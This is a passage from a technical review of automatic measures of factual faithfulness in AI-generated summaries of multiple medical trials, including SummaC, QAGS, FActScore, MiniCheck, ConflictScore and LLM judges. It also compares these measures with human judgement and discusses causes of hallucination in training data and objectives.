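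SummaC = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

Here *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and *N* is the number of summary sentences. The example scores 0.67 and would score 0.985 without the unsupported sentence.

One could apply SummaC to several papers by listing all their sentences as rows. But only the best match counts, so a sentence in another paper that contradicts the summary has no effect on the score. Extra rows also make accidental matches more likely. Suppose an NLI model wrongly gives a high score to 1% of unrelated pairs, and that these mistakes are independent. An unsupported summary sentence then has a 28% chance of at least one false match in a 33-sentence news article, and a 63% chance in ten abstracts totalling 100 sentences.

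A second version of SummaC uses more than a single value for each summary sentence. It counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 ranges of entailment probability, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score. The counts still can't distinguish a source sentence that contradicts the summary from one on another topic, since both have entailment probabilities near zero. Laban and colleagues tried adding the probabilities of contradiction and found little benefit, but each of their test summaries had a single news article as its source.

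The method also has difficulty with summary sentences that combine facts from several source sentences. Laban and colleagues tried comparing two source sentences at a time. That may help when the two facts are in adjacent sentences, but not when they are in different papers.

### Asking the same questions of the summary and the sources

If a summary is faithful, it should give the same answers as its source to questions about its content. Wang, Cho and Lewis turned this idea into a measure called QAGS. A model writes 20 questions about names and noun phrases in the summary. A question-answering model then answers each one twice, from the source and from the summary, by picking out a short passage. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers:

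QAGS = (1/*K*) Σ F1(answer from source, answer from summary)

*K* is the number of questions, and F1 combines precision and recall as ROUGE does. In one example, a summary of a rugby report states that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. The answer the model finds in the report is Joel Moon, so the summary gets no credit for that question.

When there are several trials, the same question can have different answers. For the light therapy trials, the answer to "How much longer did people sleep?" is "30 minutes" in trial A and "no difference" in the other two. A summary that says 30 minutes gets a full score if the model picks the passage from trial A, and zero if it picks one from trial B. The paper's general formula would account for this disagreement because it compares probability distributions over all possible answers, but QAGS keeps only the most likely answer. The choice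 of questions is also a weakness, because words such as "not" and "probably" are seldom the answer to a question about a noun phrase.

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested each part of this procedure separately and built an improved version. It discards questions that can't be answered from the summary, which are usually badly written. A trained model compares the answers to the remaining questions, so a paraphrase can count as a match. If a question can't be answered from the source, the summary gets zero for it.

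That last rule catches invented details well in a summary of one article, but it also penalises synthesis. A summary of the light therapy trials could correctly give the total number of participants as 1,800. That total appears in none of the papers, so the question "How many people took part?" would probably score zero. Fabbri and colleagues also combined their measure with SummaC, which has the same difficulty with facts spread over several papers.

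### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic claims and calculated the share that a trusted source supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

They checked individual claims rather than whole sentences because a sentence is often only partly right. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote at the time, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. To check a claim automatically, their program retrieves relevant passages from the source and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false.

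Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

- Whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate.
- Every claim is equally important.
- Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

These assumptions are reasonable for the biographies that Min and colleagues checked against Wikipedia. Only one of the 30 unsupported claims they examined involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia. They say the measure doesn't apply to sources that often conflict, and medical studies often do. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same three assumptions.

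The second assumption is also wrong for evidence summaries. A summary with nine correct details about the trials' methods and one wrong conclusion would score 0.9, even though the conclusion is what most readers want to know. The formula also doesn't penalise omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she became queen.

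*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model for checking claims cheaply. Its rule for several documents is explicit:

support for a claim = maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, claim)

*M* is 1 if document *D*ⱼ supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so a claim passes if any document supports it. The developers dropped the separate label for contradiction because contradictions were rare in their test data. They also assumed that one document would be enough to verify any supported claim.

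The developers trained the small model to combine facts within a document. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together, then wrote documents around them, some with one of the two sentences missing. The model had to learn that the incomplete documents didn't support the fact. In principle, a user could join several papers into one long document and rely on this ability. But none of the test data required evidence from separate documents, which they list as a limitation.

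### Using a large language model as the judge

Many evaluators now give an LLM the sources and a claim, and ask whether the sources support it. The LLM needs no special training, and the instructions can cover almost anything, including effect direction and hedging. This method used to be expensive. In 2024, checking about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4, compared with $0.24 for the small model in *MiniCheck*.

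A judge still needs a rule for sources that disagree. If it can only answer "supported" or "unsupported", neither answer is correct for a claim that one trial supports and another contradicts. The evaluator must also decide whether to show the judge all the papers together. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConflictScore* that this is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long inputs. If the judge reads one paper at a time, a separate formula has to combine its answers. The simplest formula counts a claim as supported if any one paper supports it.

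An evaluator could ask an LLM to extract each trial's estimate, pool the estimates and compare the result with the summary. This would be closer to what a human reviewer does, but many abstracts don't report the numbers needed.

### ConflictScore

Liu and colleagues published a measure in June 2026 that keeps the documents separate. An LLM first splits the summary into claims. It then compares each claim with each document and chooses one of three labels: supports, contradicts or irrelevant. Let *D*⁺ be the number of documents that support a claim and *D*⁻ the number that contradict it. The claim is conflicted if both numbers are above zero. There are two scores:

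CS-C = conflicted claims / all claims

CS-R = the average over all claims of *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻)

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. In one example, a model wrote that the internet protocol IPv6 "is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4". One document supported this claim and five contradicted it, so CS-C was 1 and CS-R was 5/6, or 0.83. In another example, four of a response's six claims were conflicted, which made CS-C 0.67 and CS-R 0.38. Every claim in that response had at least one supporting document, so its FActScore would have been a perfect 1.0.

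The scores work best alongside a measure of support. If every document contradicts a claim, the claim doesn't count as conflicted and adds nothing to CS-C. If every document is irrelevant to a claim, as with a wholly invented finding, the fraction in CS-R is 0/0, and the program has to assign a value by convention.

Liu and colleagues also count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. They wanted to reward sentences such as "Coffee can improve alertness but may disrupt sleep", which can fairly summarise two documents that each cover one half. But the rule may also reward vagueness. For example, "The drug may or may not reduce heart attacks" would probably get a perfect score on almost any set of trials.

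To test how well the labelling detects conflicts, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets. It contains 2,293 claims with accompanying documents, and the task is to decide whether the documents conflict over the claim. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the overall F1 was 0.94. The percentages in the table are the shares of claims it classified correctly.

| Dataset | Source of the conflict | Items with a conflict | Items without |
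|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | edited passages that contradict the originals | 424 (91%) | 374 (100%) |
| MacNoise, two sets | passages an LLM rewrote to give wrong answers | 210 (91%) | 200 (95%) |
| AmbigDocs | documents about different things with the same name | 291 (84%) | 360 (100%) |
| ConflictingQA | web pages that disagree on contentious questions | 355 (94%) | 79 (84%) |

GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar overall scores, at 0.93 and 0.94.

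Most of the items without a conflict were easy, so these results are less impressive than they look. In every dataset except ConflictingQA, Liu and colleagues made these items by combining one supporting document with two random, unrelated documents. Only the 79 items from ConflictingQA test whether the labeller can recognise agreement among documents on the same question. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly reported a conflict in 13 of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 23. None of the datasets consists of trial reports, so the test doesn't show how the models would label a non-significant result.

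The benchmark also counts some apparent disagreements as real ones. One claim in AmbigDocs is about a Thomas Douglas who acquired land for a settlement, but the document paired with it is about Thomas Monteath Douglas, an army officer in India. The model labelled the document irrelevant, which seems right, but the benchmark's answer was "contradicts". By that standard, trials of two different drugs with similar names would contradict each other.

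Liu and colleagues examined by hand 50 of the cases where the labeller disagreed with the benchmark, about a third of the total. In 28, the benchmark's label was at fault, for example because the answer had gone out of date. Another 11 involved a document that contradicted itself, 6 were mistakes in reasoning, and 5 came from confusion between people or things with similar names. The labeller's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than its score. But the study covered only disagreements, so it couldn't find cases where both the labeller and the benchmark were wrong.

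The self-inconsistent documents are the most relevant to science. One of them, a web page about whether cats understand human emotions, gives evidence for the claim and then ends by denying that cats can read minds. The model labelled the page "contradicts", but the benchmark label was "supports". Similarly, an abstract may report a benefit for one outcome and none for another, and a single label for the whole document can't express both results.

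**How models scored.** Liu and colleagues then used the measure on reports by GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B. They took 100 contentious questions from ConflictingQA and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject of each, based on documents that disagreed. One version of the prompt didn't mention disagreement, another told the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules on hedging and attribution. The CS-C scores were:

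| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

About half of the claims were conflicted under every prompt, and Qwen3-32B did worst with the most detailed rules. CS-R stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, so on average the documents supported the claims far more than they contradicted them, and a typical conflicted claim contradicted a minority of the documents.

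The measure may be partly responsible for the models' apparent failure to follow the instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules led models to write sentences such as "Source A reports X, and source B reports Y." If the program splits this into two claims, a source document disagrees with each one, and both can count as conflicted even though the report is balanced. The results therefore can't show how much of the problem comes from the writing and how much from the splitting.

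The computation required also limits the measure's use. The measure checks each claim separately against each document, so a summary with 20 claims about 17 studies would take 340 checks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the 2,293 benchmark items took about six hours.

### Scoring the three heart-attack trials

The abstracts of trials 1 and 2 would probably report no significant difference in heart attacks, and trial 3's would report a significant reduction. A one-sentence summary could say either "The drug reduces heart attacks" or "The drug does not reduce heart attacks". The pooled result shows that the first is right.

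The scores depend on how the checker handles the phrase "no significant difference". It may equate the phrase with "no effect", which is a common mistake, or it may treat the question as open and label the abstract irrelevant.

| Interpretation and measure | "The drug works" | "The drug does not work" |
|---|---|---|
| **"No significant difference" means no effect** | | |
| Any source supports it | pass | pass |
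| CS-C | 1 | 1 |
| CS-R | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **"No significant difference" leaves the question open** | | |
| Any source supports it | pass | fail |
| CS-C | 0 | 0 |
| CS-R | 0 | 1 |

Under the first interpretation, the any-source rule passes both summaries, since trial 3 supports "The drug works" and trials 1 and 2 support "The drug does not work". CS-C also treats them alike. CS-R prefers the wrong one, "The drug does not work", because it counts each abstract equally and only one contradicts that summary, while two contradict the other. This amounts to vote counting by statistical significance. The published instructions for the labeller don't mention statistical significance, so they leave the choice between the two interpretations to the model.

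Weighting the trials by their precision would fix this example. Trial 3 has 62.6% of the weight in the meta-analysis, so the weighted CS-R would be 0.37 for the correct summary and 0.63 for the false one. Liu and colleagues say that users could weight each source by its reliability, although they are referring to authoritative and misleading websites.

Weighting the trials would not help if there were 100 of them, all as small as trial 1. They would all have equal weight and only about 29 would reach significance, so CS-R would be 0.71 for "The drug works" and 0.29 for "The drug does not work". The error comes from labelling a non-significant result as a contradiction.

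Under the second interpretation, CS-R and the any-source rule both give the right answer. CS-C is zero for both summaries because neither has documents on both sides.

A more careful summary might be "One trial found a benefit, and two found no significant difference." Each abstract supports part of that sentence, so if the program keeps it as a single claim, both conflict scores are zero, the best possible result. "All three trials estimate a reduction of about a fifth" would also get zero, provided that the abstracts give the risk ratios. ConflictScore therefore can't distinguish the summary that implies a disagreement from the one that correctly reports that the trials agree.

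## Tests of the measures against human judgement

To test a measure, researchers have people judge a set of summaries and calculate how closely the measure's scores follow those judgements. They can compare scores for individual summaries to see whether the measure separates good summaries from bad. They can also average the scores for each system to see whether the measure ranks the systems as people do.

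Ranking systems is easier than judging single summaries, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose each summary by system A is 0.1 points better than the matching one by system B, and the measure's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The measure would score A higher only 56% of the time on a single pair of summaries, but 92% of the time on averages over 100 pairs. It could help a developer choose between the systems, but would be of little use to a doctor deciding whether to trust one summary. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as a tendency to give higher scores to summaries with stock phrases.

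### Six systems from the 2022 competition

Wang and colleagues carried out the founding study for medical reviews in 2023, using summaries that six systems produced for the Cochrane dataset. Five of the systems were entries in the MSLR2022 competition, and the sixth was a baseline built on BART. All six were trained on Cochrane summaries, and none was a general-purpose LLM.

Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training answered eight questions about each of 597 summaries. They judged whether each summary was fluent and whether its population, intervention and outcome matched those in the reference summary. They also recorded the effect direction and the strength of the claim in both summaries. Separately, five raters made 452 comparisons between pairs of summaries, each time choosing the one that more accurately reflected the reference.

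Both annotators labelled 70 of the summaries, which allowed a check on how often they agreed. The usual statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Effect direction in the reference | 90% | 0.85 |
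| Effect direction in the generated summary | 90% | 0.78 |
| Strength of claim in the generated summary | 90% | 0.77 |
| Intervention matches | 77% | 0.60 |
| Fluency | 87% | 0.52 |
| Population matches | 56% | 0.33 |
| Strength of claim in the reference | 54% | 0.30 |
| Outcome matches | 36% | 0.24 |

Fluency has a middling kappa despite 87% agreement because most of the summaries were fluent, so two people would often give the same answer by chance.

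For individual summaries, none of the seven automatic measures correlated meaningfully with people's judgements of whether the effect direction was right. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. Unreliable labels can't explain this, since the annotators agreed well on direction. Even Delta-EI, which was designed to compare effect directions, had a correlation of only −0.06 (negative because lower scores are better). Only PIO-Overlap had a clear success, with a correlation of 0.36 with people's judgements of population, intervention and outcome, though this accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

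**Rankings.** The next table gives each system's rank on four of the measures and on three human judgements.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Delta-EI | PIO-Overlap | People: PIO | People: effect direction | People: overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
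| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

SciSpace came first or second on five of the seven measures, including all three that compare vectors, but people liked its summaries least. They preferred those of ITTC-1, which was fifth on both ROUGE and BERTScore. ITTC-2 had the best Delta-EI score, yet people ranked it last on effect direction.

With only six systems, however, a rank correlation has to be about 0.89 to reach statistical significance. Only the correlation between PIO-Overlap and the human PIO ranking, at 0.94, is that high. Leaving out one system, SciSpace, would raise ROUGE's correlation with overall preference from 0.03 to 0.40. The human ranking is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues resampled the raters' choices 10,000 times, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original. So the study doesn't prove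 that ROUGE generally ranks systems wrongly, but it gives no reason to trust ROUGE either.

Overall preference is a poor guide to whether a summary gets the evidence right. ITTC-2 came second in preference but last for both effect direction and strength of claim. Across the six systems, the raters' preferences correlated with fluency and PIO, but hardly at all with effect direction.

### Stock phrases

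ITTC-2's trouble with effect direction may come partly from repeating the same phrases across summaries. The eight-word string "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" appeared in 65.1% of its summaries and 55.5% of SciSpace's. The most common eight-word string in the human-written summaries appeared in only 1.5% of them. Some seven-word strings appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, and some were up to 500 times as common there as in the training summaries.

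Wang and colleagues found that up to 90% of the long repeated strings also occurred in the training summaries, and almost none in the trial abstracts that the systems were supposed to summarise. Many of these phrases are claims about the evidence, so a system that reproduces one regardless of the trial results will be wrong whenever the trials give a clear answer. The usual measures don't penalise this, and ROUGE may reward it, because many Cochrane conclusions use similar words. The repetition may also explain why the annotators agreed so much better on the strength of claims in generated summaries than in references, because stock phrases are easy to classify and human reviewers hedge in many different ways.

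The systems didn't seem to be copying the conclusion of a single trial. Their summaries matched the effect direction of the most similar trial statement in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 48% for the human-written references.

### What a reference summary can't settle

Wang and colleagues' annotators compared each output with the reference summary and didn't read the trials. Their labels therefore measure agreement with the Cochrane reviewers rather than faithfulness. The reviewers had full papers and the systems had only abstracts, so a summary could report the abstracts correctly and still be rated poorly.

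A study of hospital records suggests that a reference can depart considerably from a model's sources. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, used an LLM to split doctors' summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts. They found support for only 18.8% of these facts in the notes given to the summarising models, compared with about 65% of the facts in the models' own summaries. Discharge summaries include plans for later care that earlier notes may not contain, so the supported share is probably higher for Cochrane conclusions. The test was also strict, because a single section of the notes had to support the whole fact.

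As one would expect with reviews, ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with agreement on the unsupported facts than on the supported ones. A developer could therefore improve a system's ROUGE-L score without making the system better at using its sources.

The 2022 systems were much weaker than current LLMs, but reference-based measures are unlikely to do better on newer summaries. *References Matter* (2025) found that, on two general datasets, these measures correlated weakly or not at all with human judgement of individual summaries. The correlations were generally lower for LLM summaries than for those from older systems. As summaries improve, the differences between them get smaller and harder to detect.

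### GPT-4 as a judge of organised summaries

Experts checked summaries against the source abstracts in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025), which mainly tested whether models write better summaries when the studies are already in categories. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-7B, all from 2023 or early 2024, summarised one-sentence claims from the studies in Cochrane reviews. The models received the claims either as a plain list or under headings that an LLM or an expert had devised. In a recursive version, Mistral-7B summarised each category, then combined the results.

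Two experts with postgraduate degrees in biomedical fields compared each summary with ten of its source abstracts, one at a time. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the summary included the abstract's key claim (coverage) and whether it reported that claim accurately (factuality). GPT-4 answered the same questions, and its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality.

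Several dedicated measures of factuality did worse. One was FIZZ, which splits a summary into atomic claims and looks for source sentences that entail them. Its standard version scores a summary by its worst-supported claim, and its average for every group of summaries was between 0.00 and 0.15, which left little room to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. ROUGE and BERTScore did about as well as GPT-4 on factuality, at 0.59 and 0.56. This doesn't contradict the 2023 study, because Hsu and colleagues calculated these scores against the sources instead of a reference summary. Both measures may simply have given higher scores to summaries that stayed close to the sources' wording.

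GPT-4's correlations make it look more reliable than it was. Its kappa with the experts was 0.50 for coverage and only 0.35 for factuality. A constant difference between two raters affects kappa but not correlation, and GPT-4's average factuality ratings were 0.7 to 0.9 points above the experts' for every group of summaries. The experts' kappas with each other were 0.52 and 0.69, though the paper is inconsistent about which is for coverage and which is for factuality. GPT-4's published averages for the two qualities are identical in every row, while the experts' differ by at least half a point. Either GPT-4 didn't distinguish coverage from factuality or the table contains a copying error.

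Organising the input had mixed effects. Mistral-7B was the only model for which the experts rated both the plain and the organised versions for factuality. The last column below comes from four other experts, who chose between paired summaries from all the models and the published reviews.

| Summary | Coverage | Factuality | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain list | 3.86 | 3.18 | 36% |
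| Mistral-7B, LLM's categories | 3.25 | 2.62 | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, expert's categories | 3.81 | 3.27 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B, recursive, expert's categories | 3.51 | 2.70 | 58% |
| Published review abstract | 3.07 | 2.30 | 20% |

An LLM's categories seem to have made the summaries less accurate, although the drop in factuality could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.17 and 0.28. Experts' categories made little difference. The recursive version was the most popular of the four by a wide margin, despite its low factuality, and Hsu and colleagues found no correlation between factuality and preference. For GPT-4 and Claude 3, organising the input did not consistently increase preference for the summaries.

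The published reviews got the lowest factuality rating. This probably reflects the question raters were asked more than the quality of the reviews. A review that pools 20 trials into one estimate doesn't repeat the key claim of each abstract, so it will do badly when raters check it against one abstract at a time. A model that lists individual findings has an advantage in such a test, even if it doesn't combine them into an overall conclusion.

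### Newer judges and claim checkers

On individual claims, a good 2026 language model judge can agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) had two doctors compare atomic claims from AI-written conclusions with published Cochrane reviews. The doctors labelled each claim supported, contradicted or not supported, which took about six minutes per claim. They chose the same label 69% of the time, for a kappa of 0.52, and the average kappa between GPT-5.4 mini and the doctors was 0.51. The doctors also judged whether the AI's conclusion covered particular points from the review. Here the kappa between the doctors was 0.66, and the average kappa between the model and the doctors was 0.70.

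These figures are encouraging, but they may be slightly too high. Jung and colleagues chose the best combination of model, prompt and settings using the same labelled claims they used to measure its performance. Only 19 of the 129 claims in the main test contradicted the review, so the test gives limited information about the most serious errors. The judge also compared claims with a finished review, in which experts had already reconciled the studies, which is easier than checking claims against the studies themselves.

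Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors before any claim is judged. The doctors found 96.4% of the extracted claims faithful to the original sentence, but one of the failures is of a kind that matters when studies conflict. The original sentence stated that melatonin reduced the toxicity of chemotherapy in "some studies". The extracted claim left out those words, which made the association sound more general.

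Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models as judges of whole summaries. For each source text, the judges and a group of crowd workers rated one human summary and five by the models themselves. The judges agreed with most of the crowd workers on which of two summaries was more faithful in 73% to 83% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The figures combine five datasets, including news articles about scientific papers and multi-document news, so they don't measure how well the judges would do on summaries of a set of trials.

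The judges also favoured their own summaries. When the other four judges rated faithfulness, human summaries scored 0.49 points above Claude's on a five-point scale. Adding Claude's own ratings reduced the gap to 0.26. As one of five judges, Claude must have been about 1.15 points more generous to its own summaries than the others were. Anyone using an LLM to evaluate summaries should therefore choose a different model from the one that wrote them.

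A measure that agrees with crowd workers may not agree with experts. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), experts rating news summaries agreed well with one another on factual consistency, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 (a statistic similar to kappa). Their agreement with crowd workers was no higher than 0.25 on any quality rated.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Unlike a correlation, this kind of review directly measures how many accepted claims are wrong. Five of the 100 were wrong, and the estimated error rate for all accepted claims was 3.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. None of the five was an outright invention. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another upgraded a recommendation from Class IIa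 to the stronger Class I.

A second automatic judge disputed some of the accepted claims, and 27.3% of these were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen accepted claims. The first figure is rough because it appears to come from 3 errors in 11 claims. Still, it suggests that running two judges and having a person check the claims they disagree on would be an inexpensive safeguard. Both judges could still make the same mistake, especially if they both treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

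A measure that agrees well with human judgement on one dataset may not do so on another. In *PlainQAFact* (2025), a question-answering measure designed for plain-language biomedical summaries had correlations of 0.81 and 0.75 with human labels on two datasets. On a third dataset, the highest correlation for any measure was 0.47.

### Why experts disagree

Medical text is difficult to judge even when there is only one source. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three crowd workers checked each summary for faithfulness, aided by an LLM's arguments for and against. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 for medical papers, the lowest of six domains, and 0.67 for news.

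Experts may agree even less when they have to combine several trials. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts judged health claims from Reddit against ten trial abstracts per claim. In the final round, after hours of discussion about the guidelines, their agreement on whether the evidence supported the claim had a kappa of only 0.12.

That figure exaggerates the disagreement. The final round had just five claims, and all five experts found no relevant abstracts for three of them. Since 20 of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", chance alone would produce agreement at least 64% of the time, which makes a high kappa hard to reach. Reddit posts are also vaguer than most sentences in a scientific summary.

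The more detailed results are harder to dismiss because they resemble those of Wang and colleagues. When the experts judged whether an abstract matched the claim, their kappa was 0.71 for the intervention, 0.42 for the population and 0.20 for the outcome. Wang and colleagues' annotators also agreed most on the intervention and least on the outcome, with kappas of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.24. A trial can measure many outcomes, and it is often unclear whether two descriptions refer to the same one, whereas a treatment usually has one name. Counting "yes" and "partially" as the same answer raised Wang and colleagues' agreement on outcomes only from 36% to 44%, so the annotators disagreed about more than the choice between those two answers.

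Experts sometimes disagree because a claim is ambiguous. One Reddit user wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which could mean relieving menstrual symptoms or skipping menstruation. Experts also disagree because they judge errors by different standards. If pineapple juice eases sinus trouble slowly, one doctor may regard the claim that it works within days as a small inaccuracy, and another may regard it as dangerous advice. Joseph and colleagues found that experts who chose different labels often gave similar explanations, and accepted each other's reasoning when they discussed it.

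*MedRAGChecker* (2026) counts the causes of disagreement between annotators who rated answers to consumer health questions. The annotators' kappa on correctness was 0.32, and the automatic checker's faithfulness score correlated at 0.47 with their ratings. Of the 34 answers on which annotators differed by two points or more, 18 involved a partial answer that one of them accepted as correct. Another 9 involved unfamiliar terms or rare conditions, and in the other 7 the annotators differed in how much inaccuracy they would tolerate, for instance in a dosage range.

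People also care about different qualities in a summary. Of Wang and colleagues' five raters, one ranked the systems much as the fluency and PIO scores did, two ranked them much as the PIO and effect direction scores did, and the other two had rankings that matched few of the scores. Averaging such raters into a single "human judgement" partly combines judgements of different qualities.

Annotators agree more when the questions are more specific. For *MAPLE* (2026), people made 2,688 yes-or-no decisions about medical summaries and, after practising together, agreed on 91.7% of them. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed on effect direction 90% of the time, choosing from four possible answers. Effect direction is therefore a promising question to put to experts who have read the trials, since it concerns the overall finding and people can answer it consistently.

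## Causes in the training data and the training objective

Each stage of a language model's training can encourage hallucination. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. To build the summarisers of 2020 to 2022, researchers then fine-tuned such models by training them further on pairs of source documents and reference summaries. Chatbots go through a broader second stage called post-training, where they learn to follow instructions and to write answers that people or automatic graders score highly.

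### References that contain more than the sources

Wallace and colleagues trained BART to reproduce the conclusions of Cochrane reviews from the trials' titles and abstracts alone, whereas Cochrane reviewers work from full trial reports and often pool the results. Even the titles and abstracts didn't fit, because BART accepts only 1,024 tokens and ten abstracts of average length come to about 2,450 words. The program put in the titles first, then sentences taken alternately from the beginnings and ends of the abstracts, so the input probably included the trial authors' closing recommendations more often than the numerical results in the middle. Wallace and colleagues say that a reviewer should see through the "spin" in trial reports, which is hard to do from such extracts.

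If a target summary includes a finding that the input doesn't show, such as that the best evidence on inhaled antibiotics was for tobramycin, a model can reduce its training error on that finding only by learning what reviews of this kind usually conclude. It will then tend to write such conclusions for new trials, whatever those trials found. This would explain the stock phrases in the 2022 systems' summaries.

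There seems to be no published audit of how much of the content in the Cochrane or MS^2 reference summaries is supported by the abstracts. Audits of other datasets have found a lot of unsupported content. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) reports a manual check of 50 reference summaries, 20 of which contained information missing from the chart. A model trained on such references made extrinsic errors in 18 of 50 summaries and intrinsic errors in none. The samples are small, but this is what one would expect if the model had learned from its references to add material.

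*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) reports an automatic audit of hospital summaries. Fewer than 2,000 reference summaries mentioned only medical terms that also occurred in the patient's available notes. Patients with better-supported references had more notes, so missing input is probably part of the cause. The most obvious gap is that the notes don't cover time outside intensive care, but this doesn't explain the problem well, because the number of days outside didn't correlate with the rate of unsupported terms. Dua and colleagues found a similar lack of support in their hospital records.

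The same problem can occur with papers outside medicine. *Cited Text Spans for Scientific Citation Text Generation* (Li, Lee and Ouyang, 2023) studies models that write sentences describing a cited paper. Researchers usually give these models only the cited paper's abstract, though the human author may have been describing something in the full text. The study found that models trained this way learn to hallucinate. Multi-XScience also provides only abstracts as input, so models trained on it probably learn to hallucinate too.

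Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) came close to testing this cause directly in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They fine-tuned BART on two versions of Multi-News, a dataset in which each human-written summary covers several news articles. They cut each set of articles to a total of 800 words in one version and 500 in the other. The reference summaries stayed the same, so more of their content was missing from the 500-word inputs. Crowd workers judged 73.5% of the 800-word model's sentences consistent with the articles, compared with 66.5% of the 500-word model's. The 500-word model also rephrased more, but a gap of 4.5 points remained at equal levels of rephrasing. Dreyer and colleagues concluded that the 500-word model had learned to hallucinate more. However, that model also had less text to work from when it wrote the test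 summaries, which may explain some of the gap.

Evaluation, like training, can reward details that the source doesn't support. *SummVis* (2021) shows a reference summary of a news article that includes a name, Timothy Winslow, that isn't in the article. One model's summary correctly referred to a "man", while another invented the name "David". A measure based on similarity of meaning gave "David" the higher score.

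### One wrong word among 75

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the reference summary as probable as possible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the words before it. The quantity that training minimises, called the loss, is therefore a sum over the words:

loss = −Σₜ ln *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁, *D*)

*D* is the set of source documents and *w*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the reference. Huang and colleagues point out that maximising likelihood word by word doesn't necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

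Suppose the reference is "There was no reduction in the risk of heart attack", and the only uncertainty about the finding is whether the third word should be "no" or "a".

| | Probability of "no" | Probability of each other word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 + 9 × 0.105 = 1.64 |
| Model 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.01 + 9 × 0.223 = 2.02 |

Training would prefer model 1, which predicts the wording better but does no better than a coin toss on the finding.

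The imbalance is greater in a Cochrane conclusion of 75 words. Raising the probability of "no" from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.69, which is less than the 0.74 reduction from raising the probability of each of the other 74 words from 0.500 to 0.505.

The loss penalises confident mistakes. If the reference contains "no" and the model gave that word a probability of 1%, the word would add 4.6 to the loss. An equally unexpected synonym, such as "decrease" where the model favoured "reduction", would also add 4.6, because the loss has no term for how much a word changes the meaning.

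This shows that training gives the finding little weight, but it doesn't show that training favours false findings. If the inputs settle the question, the model must still give "no" a high probability to reach the lowest possible loss. If they don't, the model reaches the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in the training data. For example, if 60% of reviews with similar inputs report no reduction, the ideal model gives "no" a probability of 60%. The objective and the incomplete inputs therefore make each other's effects worse.

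### What the model learned earlier

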